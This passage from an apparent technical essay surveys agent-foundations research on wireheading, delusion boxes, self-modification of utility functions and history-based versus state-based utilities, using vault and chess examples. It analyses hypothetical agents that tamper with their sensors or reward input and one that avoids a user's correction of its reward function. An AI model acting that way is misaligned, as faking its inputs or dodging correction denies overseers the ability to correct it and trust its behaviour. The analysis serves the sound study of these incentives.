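The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ had strictly higher expected utility than keeping π*. Then π′ must do strictly better than π* after at least one possible next observation. But π* by definition picks the best combination of action and successor after every history, so no policy can do strictly better.

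Under the proposition, an agent can still improve its predictions, since Hibbard counts that as learning from past observations and not as a change of policy. Hibbard also notes that the proposition doesn't require the utility function to be model-based, so it protects a goal-seeker's utility function equally well. The goal-seeker therefore still has a reason to use the delusion box.

The first assumption excludes some familiar agents. One is Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, whose horizon of m steps moves forward as the agent does. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that an agent with a moving horizon of N steps will want its successor to look only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, so that both plan for the same end date. An example from the discussion of the essay is a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later, the hedonist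 will worry about repayment, so the plan works better if it somehow prevents that worry. The agent therefore has a reason to modify itself even though its utility function never changes.

The third assumption does more work than it seems to. It settles every tie in favour of no change, so Hibbard has shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, wanted a result about all optimal policies, and compared three ways for an agent to evaluate its future:

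| Agent | Scores each future step with | Assumes that later actions come from | Attitude to changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either its present or its future policy | Seeks the change |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

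Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. For a hedonistic agent, this is the best possible action. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value any future can have.

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function to judge the command that would rewrite that function, but it assumes that its present policy will go on choosing the moves. It therefore expects the rewrite to make no difference to the game, and may run the command by accident or for no reason. So judging by the present function isn't enough even to preserve that function. A realistic agent also predicts that a future self with a constant utility would have no reason to play well. If it expects to win 80% of its games without the change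 and 5% with it, it rejects the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove in this 2016 paper that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the agent will also act optimally by its original utility function under every later policy it adopts, however it breaks ties. The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to. It assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do, and that neither the agent's percepts nor its utility depends on the modifications themselves. The 2021 paper shows why this last assumption matters. If others can read the agent's utility function, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

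According to a footnote to the theorem, the chess agent might alter the chessboard program instead of its utility function, so that the program reports high rewards without any wins. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of input tampering.

An agent that protects its utility function will protect it even when it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues showed this in 2021 with another grid, where the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. Certain tiles also let the agent change the function. An ordinary reward maximizer sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the tiles and the user, and goes on collecting rocks. A third agent judges by its present function but plans as though that function would also govern its later actions. It therefore has no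 reason to seek or avoid a change, so it walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

That third agent evaluates its future the same way the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper does. Its indifference is dangerous when it might damage itself but useful when its designers want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

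Judging the future by the present utility function also explains part of a human example. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His world model predicts that addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his family, and by his present motives that is a bad outcome. Hibbard offers this as support for defining utility on a world model, but the example depends just as much on his using his present motives to judge the outcome. Someone who now cared only about feeling good would also judge by present motives, and might well take the drug.

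## How do Hibbard's model-based utility functions work?

Hibbard proposed that an artificial agent could first infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from that model. His paper on model-based utility draws the idea from introspection. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He was judging their happiness by his mental model rather than by anything he could observe at that moment. Because he cared about the dogs, he would also avoid any delusion that spoiled the model. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he knows that films are make-believe and keeps them out of his model of the real world.

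### From a history to a utility

The agent first looks for the program that best explains its history h. As in AIXI, a program's prior weight ρ(q) halves with each extra bit of length. The agent chooses the most probable program:

q0 = the q that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the agent's observations in response to its actions. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives the same observations a probability of 0.125. If the fair-coin program is ten bits shorter, its higher prior outweighs this small difference, so the agent chooses it at first. But if 80% of later observations are 1s, each one favors the longer program by about 0.28 bits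 on average, and the agent switches to it after about 36 of them.

AIXI averages over all the deterministic programs that fit its history, whereas Hibbard's agent uses a single program, q0, which can contain chance events. He suggests writing q0 as a Markov decision process or a dynamic Bayesian network. A dynamic Bayesian network is a list of variables, each with a rule that gives its next value or the probabilities of its next values. The agent also uses q0 to predict observations, and it plans with the same recursion as before. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments still apply to an agent that predicts this way. A reward-seeker with an excellent world model would still use the delusion box, so the utility function has to change too.

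The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model, and so can't name any of the model's variables. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to write a specification, which the agent later matches to some structure in q0. His example is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might include his name, address, physical description and photographs, and the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard doesn't explain how the matching would work. He refers to research on recognizing people and objects, and assumes that the utility function includes a matching algorithm. This is a large assumption, because the agent's whole goal depends on the match.

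Once the agent has matched the specification, it can compute utility. Let z be a sequence of internal states that q0 might have gone through while producing the history. The agent scores each possible sequence and averages the scores, weighted by how probable each sequence is given the history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) · u(h, z)

The probabilities work like the belief state described earlier, but they cover the whole sequence of hidden states instead of only the latest one. A designer can therefore assign utility to facts about the past, such as that the diamond has never left the vault.

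If only one true-or-false variable matters, the sum has just two terms. For the diamond in the vault, it is

u(h) = P(present | h, q0) · 1 + P(absent | h, q0) · 0

With the beliefs worked out earlier, the utility is 0.5 if the agent taped the lens and 1 if it guarded the vault and sees a diamond. The two histories contain the same picture and differ only in the agent's actions. Hibbard stresses that the utility function therefore needs the actions as well as the observations. Otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blinded itself.

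Everitt and colleagues call this approach "belief-based rewards". They describe an agent that feeds its belief states directly into the reward function and uses its observations only to keep those beliefs grounded in reality.

Hibbard also wanted the utility function to be something that a computer could calculate. No known algorithm finds the most probable program in general, but an agent can settle for a good one, for example by searching only programs up to a certain length. His Proposition 1 states that u(h) is finitely computable on three conditions:

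- the model is a Markov decision process or a dynamic Bayesian network
- the agent finds the model by a finite computation, which may be approximate
- the matching algorithm always halts, even if it finds no match

The proof is that the agent can find the model and match the specification in finitely many steps, and the sum has finitely many terms because these models have finitely many internal states. The proposition guarantees only that the calculation ends. If the algorithm matches John Smith's description to somebody else, the agent will still finish the calculation but get the wrong utility.

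### What the designer has to know in advance

Hibbard distinguishes three cases of prior knowledge. With complete knowledge, as in chess, the designer can program both the model and the utility function from the start. In the physical world, the designer knows something about what the environment contains but can't write a complete model, so the agent has to learn one and match specifications to it. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, Hibbard grants that a model-based utility function is impossible.

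Hibbard argues that other kinds of utility function would do no better in that last case. A goal-seeker needs a test on its observations, and a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no basis for writing one. A reward-based agent just maximizes whatever arrives in its reward channel, but Hibbard replies that a designer who relies on reward is already making a strong assumption about the environment, namely that its rewards accurately indicate what the agent ought to do.

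An agent that has to learn its model can't use a model-based utility function at first. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility function, which motivates it to explore and learn, until some time step M. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) suggests that this could be the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker. At step M the agent switches to its mature, model-based function. The designer can choose M from experience with similar environments, or the agent can set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In many real settings the agent should go on learning after step M, so Hibbard would mix the two functions or alternate between them.

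The agent has to try out the delusion box during training. Otherwise its model would not include what the box does, and it could not predict that using the box would blind it. Hibbard accepts that mature agents may also experiment with the box to learn how it works.

### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. (Here r has nothing to do with reward.) They change by the following rules:

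sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The second and third rules only copy, so r is what s was one step ago, and v is what s was two steps ago. All the uncertainty comes from the 1% chance that s flips to the opposite value.

The agent has two sensors, o and p. Normally o shows the environment variable s and p shows v, while neither shows a third variable, r. If the agent sets its action variable b to true, the sensors instead show two values it chooses, c and d, which acts as a simple delusion box. Another action variable, a, is the agent's guess. Its utility is 1 when a equals r, the environment variable that neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect s, r or v, so it can only predict these variables, not protect them.

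The specification in this example is the phrase about the variable that neither sensor shows. To match it, the agent must first infer that such a variable exists, and Hibbard argues that it has enough evidence to do so. Unless all three variables are false, they run through a cycle of seven combinations as long as s doesn't flip. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce a cycle of seven. If the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something other than the sensors must have tracked its position. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules, and only the rules above, without the random flips, reproduced the cycle.

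This argument does not prove that the agent will learn the right model. The flips might keep happening by coincidence when the agent sets a to true, and the agent might conclude that a causes them. Hibbard considers such errors very unlikely after enough training. After training, the agent matches the specification to r′, its model's counterpart of r. The agent's expected utility is the probability that its guess is right.

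An agent that leaves its sensors alone always guesses correctly, because it sees s at one step and r always takes that same value at the next. The 2015 book gives this agent's accuracy as 0.99, but under these rules it is 1.

Suppose the agent turns on the box and leaves it on. It knew all three variables at the last step with accurate observations, and from then on it has to calculate their values.

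| Step with the box on | What the guess depends on | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last value of s that the agent saw | 1 |
| 2 | A predicted value of s, which may have flipped | 0.99 |
| 3 | A predicted value of s, which may have flipped | 0.99 |
| 4 | Two chances of a flip | 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 |
| 100 | 57 chances of a flip | about 0.66 |

At step 4 the blinded agent's guess is right if neither flip happened or if both did, since two flips cancel out. With k chances of a flip, the probability of being right is (1 + 0.98ᵏ)/2, which falls toward 0.5 as k grows.

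By Proposition 3, this agent will not set b to true. The utility function doesn't refer to the sensors, so no choice of c and d can raise the score. Using the box would also make the agent less sure of r later. Even a single step with the box on lowers the accuracy of its next guess from 1 to 0.99. This small loss is enough to make the agent strictly prefer to observe without the box.

### Guessing the next value

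In the second example, the agent can see the variable it cares about, s, but has to predict it one step ahead. Its one sensor normally shows s, though the agent can overwrite the sensor with a value it chooses, as in the first example. A coin toss resets s every fourth step, and s stays the same in between. Two other hidden variables count the steps. The agent's utility is 1 if its guess at the previous step equals the current value of s, and 0 otherwise.

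An honest agent can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has a 50% chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that always overwrites its sensor never learns how the coin landed, so it averages 0.5. Hibbard concludes that an agent maximizing this utility function won't delude itself either.

The figure of 0.875 applies when the agent sees the coin before it guesses the next value. In Hibbard's formalism, each action comes before the observation of the same step, so the agent's latest information is one step older. The agent is then certain on only two steps out of four, and its average is 0.75, which is still higher than 0.5.

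But Hibbard compares only an agent that never fakes its observations with one that always does. An agent that looks at the coin once after each toss also averages 0.875, or 0.75 with the stricter timing. It already knows what the sensor would show on the other three steps, so faking those observations doesn't lower its average. The argument rules out permanent self-delusion, but the agent is still indifferent on three steps out of every four, and whether it fakes its observations then depends on how it breaks ties.

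### Does the need for information keep these agents honest?

Hibbard's general explanation of why agents with model-based utility functions will not delude themselves is that they need more accurate estimates of their environment's hidden variables to maximize utility, and they have to keep observing to get them. This fits the first example, where the agent gets utility for accurate guesses and every observation helps. It is less clear that it fits an agent with a goal other than guessing accurately.

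Suppose the guard in the vault has a delusion box, so it can fake the picture without leaving its post. While it guards the diamond, the diamond stays in place with probability 0.8. If the guard leaves the camera alone, its utility will be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.8. If it fakes the picture, its belief that the diamond is there stays at 0.8, and so does its utility. Looking at the real picture would make its estimate more accurate, but Hibbard's formula gives accuracy no value of its own, because the guard's possible beliefs after looking average to its belief before looking.

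The guard has a reason to look only if it can act on what it sees. Suppose it can leave its post to chase a thief. Chasing recovers a stolen diamond half the time, but leaving the post while the diamond is still there loses it half the time.

| | Diamond still there (probability 0.8) | Diamond gone (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Chase | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guard that can't see does best by staying, which has an expected utility of 0.8. If it can see, it stays when the diamond is there and gives chase when it isn't, which raises the expected utility to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Seeing the true picture is now worth 0.1, so the guard would refuse to fake it for any smaller benefit.

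This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected utility of an informed decision is at least as great as that of an uninformed one, and is strictly greater if the information might affect the decision. The proof compares an agent that has to choose one action for all the cases it might be in with an agent that looks first and can choose separately for each thing it might see. Choosing separately can't lower expected utility, because the agent could always make the same choice in every case. Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in the 1920s, in a manuscript he left unpublished.

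The theorem separates two claims that Hibbard's explanation combines. The first is that under a model-based utility function, with the specification matched to the right variable, an agent has no reason to fake its observations just for how they look. This follows from what the utility function takes as input, and it holds for the forecaster and both guards. The second is that the agent has a reason *not* to fake them, which depends on whether it might see something that would change what it does. The forecaster and the guard that can give chase have such a reason, but the guard that can only stay at its post doesn't.

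*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes a similar distinction in more general terms. It defines an incentive to observe a variable as a positive value of information, and an incentive to intervene on it as a positive value of control. It also distinguishes interventions that give the agent more information from those that directly control something it values. A reward-seeker intervenes on its observations for direct control. Hibbard's utility function removes that incentive, but it can't guarantee an incentive to observe. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise notes that an agent that maximizes exact expected utility values information only instrumentally, through its planning.

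Hibbard recognized that an agent in a deterministic environment can stop needing observations. Once it has learned an accurate model, it can predict what will happen without them, so its utility function gives no extra value to further observation. In the first example, if s never flipped, the agent's guesses would stay perfect with the box on, and the agent would be indifferent to using the box. In the 2015 book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

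That answer isn't enough, because uncertainty alone doesn't make observation valuable. The coin in Hibbard's second example is random, yet three observations out of four are worthless to the agent. The guard that can only stay at its post is uncertain about the diamond and still gains nothing by looking. Hibbard's answer is stronger if he means that a complex agent in the physical world will nearly always face decisions that depend on what it sees. That is plausible for most agents most of the time, but it depends on their tasks, and neither the physics nor the utility function guarantees it.

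An indifferent agent gains nothing by faking its observations, but even a tiny advantage could lead it to do so. If replaying a stored picture used slightly less power than running the camera, and the saved power made the vault's lock a little more reliable, the guard would replay the picture. Given what the guard believes, this is good for the diamond, but if its model is wrong, it will no longer see anything that could correct it. Because the guard plans with the single most probable model, it gives no weight to the possibility that this model is wrong. Hibbard's suggestion of mixing some of the training function into the mature one would help, because it would give the agent a separate reason to keep learning.

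Everitt and colleagues describe another way to give the agent a reason to look. The reward function can give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. For example, the guard might receive 1 only if it is at least 95% sure that the diamond is in the vault. If it watches an accurate picture, it will become that confident with probability 0.8. If it fakes the picture, its confidence stays at 80% and it receives nothing. This gives even a guard with no other decisions to make a strong reason to keep its camera accurate.

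The drawback is that such an agent also values being sure. Suppose it could move the diamond to a sealed safe, where it couldn't see the diamond. The diamond would remain there with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 in the vault. Hibbard's formula, applied to the diamond alone, favors the safe. But the agent that needs to be 95% sure leaves the diamond in the vault, where it can see it.

### When an agent might prefer not to see

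Good's theorem also has conditions, and when they fail, a model-based agent can have a reason to avoid an observation. The information must be free, and getting it must not change anything relevant. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusions from what it observes and then choose the best action. If someone is about to tamper with its reasoning so that it will believe the opposite of whatever it observes, it may be better off not looking.

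*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail in games, where an agent's actions affect how likely different states are. For example, if thieves sent threats only to guards who could read them, a guard with a covered screen would receive none, and the diamond might be safer as a result. Ring and Orseau's delusion box can't produce such a case because the inner environment can't react to the box, whereas thieves could see tape over a real lens.

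A guard that covers its screen for this reason isn't wireheading, because its utility function is about the diamond and it expects the diamond to be safer. But someone who watched only its behaviour might struggle to distinguish it from an agent that had taped the lens to enjoy the picture.

### What the two examples leave unproved

Hibbard states that the paper offers two examples and no proof that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. In a later note, Hibbard again described the result as examples of agents that do not choose to self-delude. Proposition 3 is proved, but only for one agent in one environment, and the proof assumes that the agent has learned the right model.

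The examples also favour Hibbard's case. In both, the agent has to guess a variable that its actions can't affect, so accurate information directly increases its utility. Neither example includes a trade-off between information and other goals, like the one an agent guarding a diamond faces when the safe protects the diamond better but hides it. Hibbard adds that there can be no guarantee about an agent built in the physical world, where it might make a mistake or other agents might corrupt it.

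Everitt and colleagues list further conditions for belief-based rewards to work. The reward function has to interpret the agent's belief states correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misreads. The observations also have to reveal something about the task at least some of the time. If no possible picture could show whether the diamond is real, nothing would push a model that the agent trains only to predict pictures to represent the difference between a real diamond and a glass one, so the utility function would have nothing to match.

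Hibbard concedes that a specification may fail in this way. In the first example, the model might have contained no unobserved variable, or several. An agent that can't find a match may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find one. Hibbard expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match.

The second example shows how easily a specification could also match the wrong thing. The specification describes the variable that the agent observes, and the agent is supposed to match it to s, the coin itself. The agent can do this because it overwrote its sensor a few times in training and found that the old value came back afterward, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. If the agent had never overwritten its sensor, the coin and the sensor reading would have agreed at every step. The shortest model would then have used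 a single variable for both, and the agent could not have told which of them its utility function was about.

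## Is a utility over states more than a utility over histories?

Hibbard's formula averages over hidden states, but it gives a single number, u(h), for each history. An agent that looked those numbers up in a table, without any notion of a diamond or a hidden state, would make the same choices. The same is true of any state-based utility function as long as the agent's prior stays fixed.

### From states to histories

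Let s be the sequence of states over a life of m steps and h the complete history. If the agent follows policy π, the probability of getting both is

P(s, h | π) = P(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) · P(oₜ | sₜ)

The policy appears only in the factors π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁), which depend on the history and not on the states. For a given h, these factors are the same for every sequence of states, so they cancel when the agent works out P(s | h). That probability is therefore the same under every policy that could have produced h, and the expected utility of π is

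E[u(s) | π] = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σₛ P(s | h) · u(s) = Σₕ P(h | π) · u′(h)

where u′(h) = E[u(s) | h] is the utility the agent expects given everything it has done and observed. Since u and u′ give every policy the same expected utility, they also rank all policies the same way. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, the inner sum runs over pairs of an environment and a sequence of states, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

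Everitt and Hutter use this conversion in their 2018 report and call it a "type cast", a programmer's term for turning one kind of data into another. They need it because a designer cares about states, while the agent's utility function takes histories. They convert the designer's function and define misalignment as the expected gap between the converted function and the agent's own. They prove that the designer's expected utility is at least the agent's expected utility minus this gap.

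The cancellation depends on the assumption that the state affects the agent's actions only through the history. Suppose a thief sometimes releases a gas that makes the guard tape over the lens, whatever it had planned to do. The tape is proof of a thief if the guard's policy was to leave the lens clear, but it isn't evidence of one if the policy was to tape the lens anyway. The same history then has a different expected utility under each policy, so no single u′ fits both. Everitt and Hutter's model allows the environment to alter the policy in this way, so their proof conditions on the agent's initial policy as well as its history.

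### The vault again

In the vault, only three histories are possible:

| History | Probability if the agent guards | Probability if the agent tapes | u′(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, see diamond | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| guard, see none | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| tape, see diamond | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected value of u′ is 0.8 for guarding and 0.5 for taping, the same as for the agent that cares about the diamond itself.

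As Hibbard stressed, scores like these depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A function of the observations alone can't produce the right choice for the right reason. If seeing a diamond scores x and seeing none scores y, guarding beats taping only if 0.8x + 0.2y > x, which means y > x. Such an agent would guard the vault because guarding leaves some chance of seeing it empty, and it would throw the diamond away if it could.

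### What happens if the agent changes its mind?

The function u′ contains the agent's prior as well as its utility function. Suppose the agent comes to believe that a taped camera deters thieves, so that the diamond stays with probability 0.9 if the agent tapes the lens. An agent with the state-based function now tapes, because 0.9 is more than 0.8, though its goal has not changed. An agent that still uses the scores in the table gives taping 0.5 and goes on guarding, because those scores have the old belief built into them.

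If the agent changed its mind about the thieves because of its observations, u′ already accounts for the change, because the evidence is part of the history. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 that taping deters thieves and 0.8 that it doesn't. The diamond stays with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as before. If the agent first reads a police report that could exist only in the first case, u′ assigns 0.9 to the history "read report, tape, see diamond", and it did so before the agent read anything. After reading the report, both agents would tape.

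The two utility functions can stop being equivalent when the agent's beliefs change in some way other than Bayesian updating. Engineers might install a better world model, or the agent might think of a possibility to which its prior gave no weight. An ideal Bayesian agent with every possibility in its prior would never need such a change, but a practical agent would. The designer would then have to recalculate u′ for every history, while the state-based function could stay the same, provided the new model still had a variable for the diamond.

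For the same reason, u′ alone does not determine the state-based function. A score of 0.5 for "tape, see diamond" might belong to an agent that cares about the diamond and thinks it has an even chance of being there, or to one that loves pictures of diamonds and mildly dislikes tape. The two agents make the same choices in the vault under a fixed prior, but only the first one tapes after the change of belief.

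The prior matters most for whatever the agent can't check, such as the diamond behind a taped lens.

### A reward for doing as one is told

In Claim 7 of their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, then there is a history-based reward function for it that avoids the problem of tampering with the function's input. They prove this by constructing the function. A complete history shows whether the agent has followed the policy at every step, so the function can give reward for as long as the agent has done so and stop at the first departure. In their grid with the fake diamonds, such a function gives reward only if the agent steps up, then right, and then stops, so an agent that goes off to fake its view gets none.

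As Everitt and colleagues point out, this is useless in practice, because a designer who already knows the policy could just program it. The policy may also be too large to write down. With two possible observations per step and a life of 20 steps, a deterministic policy must specify an action for 2²⁰ − 1 situations, more than a million. The function also penalizes any improvement on the policy. If the guard found a safer place for the diamond, it would lose its reward if it moved the diamond there. Designers want a function that rewards finishing the task, so that the agent can look for good ways to do it.

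Claim 7 also doesn't cover an agent that replaces its reward function, since the original function applies no penalties after it is replaced. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining history-based rewards with evaluation by the present reward function.

They make a similar point about belief-based rewards like Hibbard's. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The reverse doesn't hold in general. If the guard tapes the lens for an hour and then removes the tape without a trace, its beliefs about the present may be the same as if it had never taped the lens, but a history-based function can still penalize the episode.

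Still, the belief state has a practical advantage, because the agent has already interpreted its history to form it. A designer who writes a function on raw histories has to build that interpretation into the function. To score "guard, prop up a monitor, see diamond" correctly, the function must account for how a monitor affects the camera's image, and it must also account for every other trick. Everitt and colleagues leave to future experiments which kind of function is easier to design or train, and think the best functions may use both belief states and histories.

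In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function on complete histories. The replacement takes one line of mathematics, but Heinisch calls specifying the function "strictly harder" than specifying rewards, because the designer has to know the function in advance. Heinisch describes recognizing the patterns people value as the really hard question.

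The conversion can also turn a simple function into an uncomputable one. *A Utility-Maximizing Varient of AIXI* defines utility over the program that runs the world and the agent's actions. This utility may be easy to calculate for any one program, but the equivalent u′ averages over all the programs that fit the history, and no algorithm can compute that average exactly.

Claim 7's construction works for bad policies too. A guard that tapes and untapes its lens forever maximizes a utility function that rewards doing so. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, notes that if rewards may depend on the history, one can make any policy optimal for any prior. So we can't infer what an agent will do, or even whether it is intelligent, from the fact that it maximizes some history-based utility. A utility function on the diamond's location is more informative, because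 it makes the guard's taping and untaping optimal only if the guard has very odd beliefs. This advantage disappears if the states include a log of the agent's actions, since a function on states can then reward any behaviour.

### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

Kosoy's main subject is an agent whose reward depends on things it doesn't perceive. For example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but she will probably never see the result. One could apply the same reduction at each step, replacing the real reward R(s) with a "perceived" reward, E[R(s) | h]. Kosoy shows that this replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy, with or without discounting.

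It doesn't preserve *regret*, the usual measure of an agent's performance in learning theory. Regret is the gap between the utility an agent can expect and the utility a reference agent would get if it knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy's example of this failure can easily be adapted to the vault. A guard with no sensors sits in a room with two unmarked levers and pulls one at each step. One lever locks the diamond in for that step, which is worth 1, and the other leaves it exposed, which is worth 0. The starting state is worth 0.5, and the guard has no idea which lever is which.

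With a discount factor of 0.9, the guard's expected total reward is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 whatever it does. A reference agent that knows which lever is which gets 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the guard's regret is 4.5. If the perceived reward replaces the real one, the reward is 0.5 after every history, because no history contains evidence about the levers. The reference agent then gets 5 as well, even though it still knows which lever is which. The guard's regret therefore drops to zero, although the guard is as ignorant as before and the diamond is no safer.

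So the reduction is harmless for choosing an action with given beliefs, but it hides how much worse an agent does when its beliefs are poor. Kosoy adds that the perceived reward is a more complicated function than the original, which can make learning much harder for a general-purpose algorithm.

No agent could learn to do well in the room with the levers, even though nothing in it is irreversible. To exclude such cases, Kosoy attaches rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all the observations that might follow, for every way the agent might act. If no experiment can distinguish two states, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. An instrumental reward function must also be continuous and *affine*, meaning that an even chance of two states is worth the average of the two.

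Kosoy's first theorem is that for every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment whose results the agent can score so that the expected score equals the reward of the experiment's starting state. The experiment is certain to end eventually. Conversely, every such experiment with bounded scores defines an instrumental reward function.

The agent doesn't have to perform the experiment to get the reward. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximizer with a closed box of scrap metal, which it can shape by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but that makes the machinery inside move chaotically and ruins whatever it has made. The agent should look occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see. An agent that valued the sight of paperclips would not value them behind a closed shutter.

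If the tape over the lens can be removed, a vault with the diamond and an empty vault are different instrumental states, because removing the tape would lead to different pictures. The reward function can then favour the state with the diamond. If the tape is permanent and nothing else will ever reveal what happened to the diamond, the two are the same instrumental state.

Instrumental rewards don't rule out fakes by themselves. If the experiment is only "pull off the tape and look", a glass diamond gets the same reward as a real one. The designer has to choose a function whose experiment would expose the fakes the agent could make, for instance by testing the stone's hardness.

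Kosoy's second theorem shows that an agent can learn to maximize such rewards, at least when it can see the state in full but doesn't know what the state means. The example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the colour of every ball, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. Kosoy's algorithm alternates between acting on a model drawn at random from its current beliefs and running the experiment that estimates the reward. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, its average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as a constant times the cube root of

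(1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))

When the agent perceives rewards directly, the corresponding bound has a square root. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the cube root falls to about a quarter of its value and the square root to about a seventh, so the guarantee improves more slowly when the agent has to spend time on experiments. The theorem assumes that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo.

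Others have since studied the same problem in more standard reinforcement learning. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues drop the assumption that an agent always observes its rewards, since it may, for example, have to ask a human for them. Agents are often made to explore through optimism, which means assuming the best about actions they know little about. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) found that this can lead to poor behaviour when rewards are sometimes unobservable. An optimistic agent normally gives up a bad action once it sees the low reward, but it may never do so if it never sees the reward.

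### Histories that end

Turning a state-based utility function into a history-based one requires a version of AIXI that can maximize more than a sum of rewards, such as Wyeth and Hutter's. Some programs in its prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is exactly one way to assign the missing probability to histories that end, so that the probabilities of finite and infinite histories add up to 1. The agent can then average any continuous, non-negative utility function over all these histories, and a best policy always exists.

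Treating an ending as death rather than ignorance can reverse the agent's choice. In one of the paper's environments, an agent chooses between 1 and 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Each time it chooses 2, the history has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

- If an ending is death, always choosing 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1. Always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should play safe.
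- If an ending is ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter have the agent assume the worst about what comes next. But the worst possible reward is 1 per step, so always choosing 2 is worth 1 + (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

The two readings agree when no reward is negative and a reward of 0 is possible. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of dying.

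Not every state-based utility function leads to a continuous u′. Suppose utility is 1 if the diamond ever reaches a museum. However long it has failed to arrive, it still could, so the score may not be fixed at any finite time. Discounting may not restore continuity, because evidence about an early state, such as whether the diamond was real on the first day, can turn up arbitrarily late. Kosoy's step-by-step version avoids this problem by scoring each step using the agent's beliefs at that step. With a discount, the early steps then fix the total to within a small remainder.

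Wyeth and Hutter don't recommend any particular utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of their paper, Wyeth doubts that one that is both safe and useful is easy to write down.

The utility of a finished history matters for an agent with a state-based goal, because the world goes on after the agent's history ends. Suppose the guard could collapse a thieves' tunnel, which would destroy the guard but leave the diamond safe with probability 0.95. A guard that collects a reward at each step gets nothing after its destruction, so it has a reason to refuse. Under Wyeth and Hutter's definition, a designer can assign the history "collapse tunnel, end" a utility of 0.95, and the guard will choose it over the 0.8 it gets by guarding.

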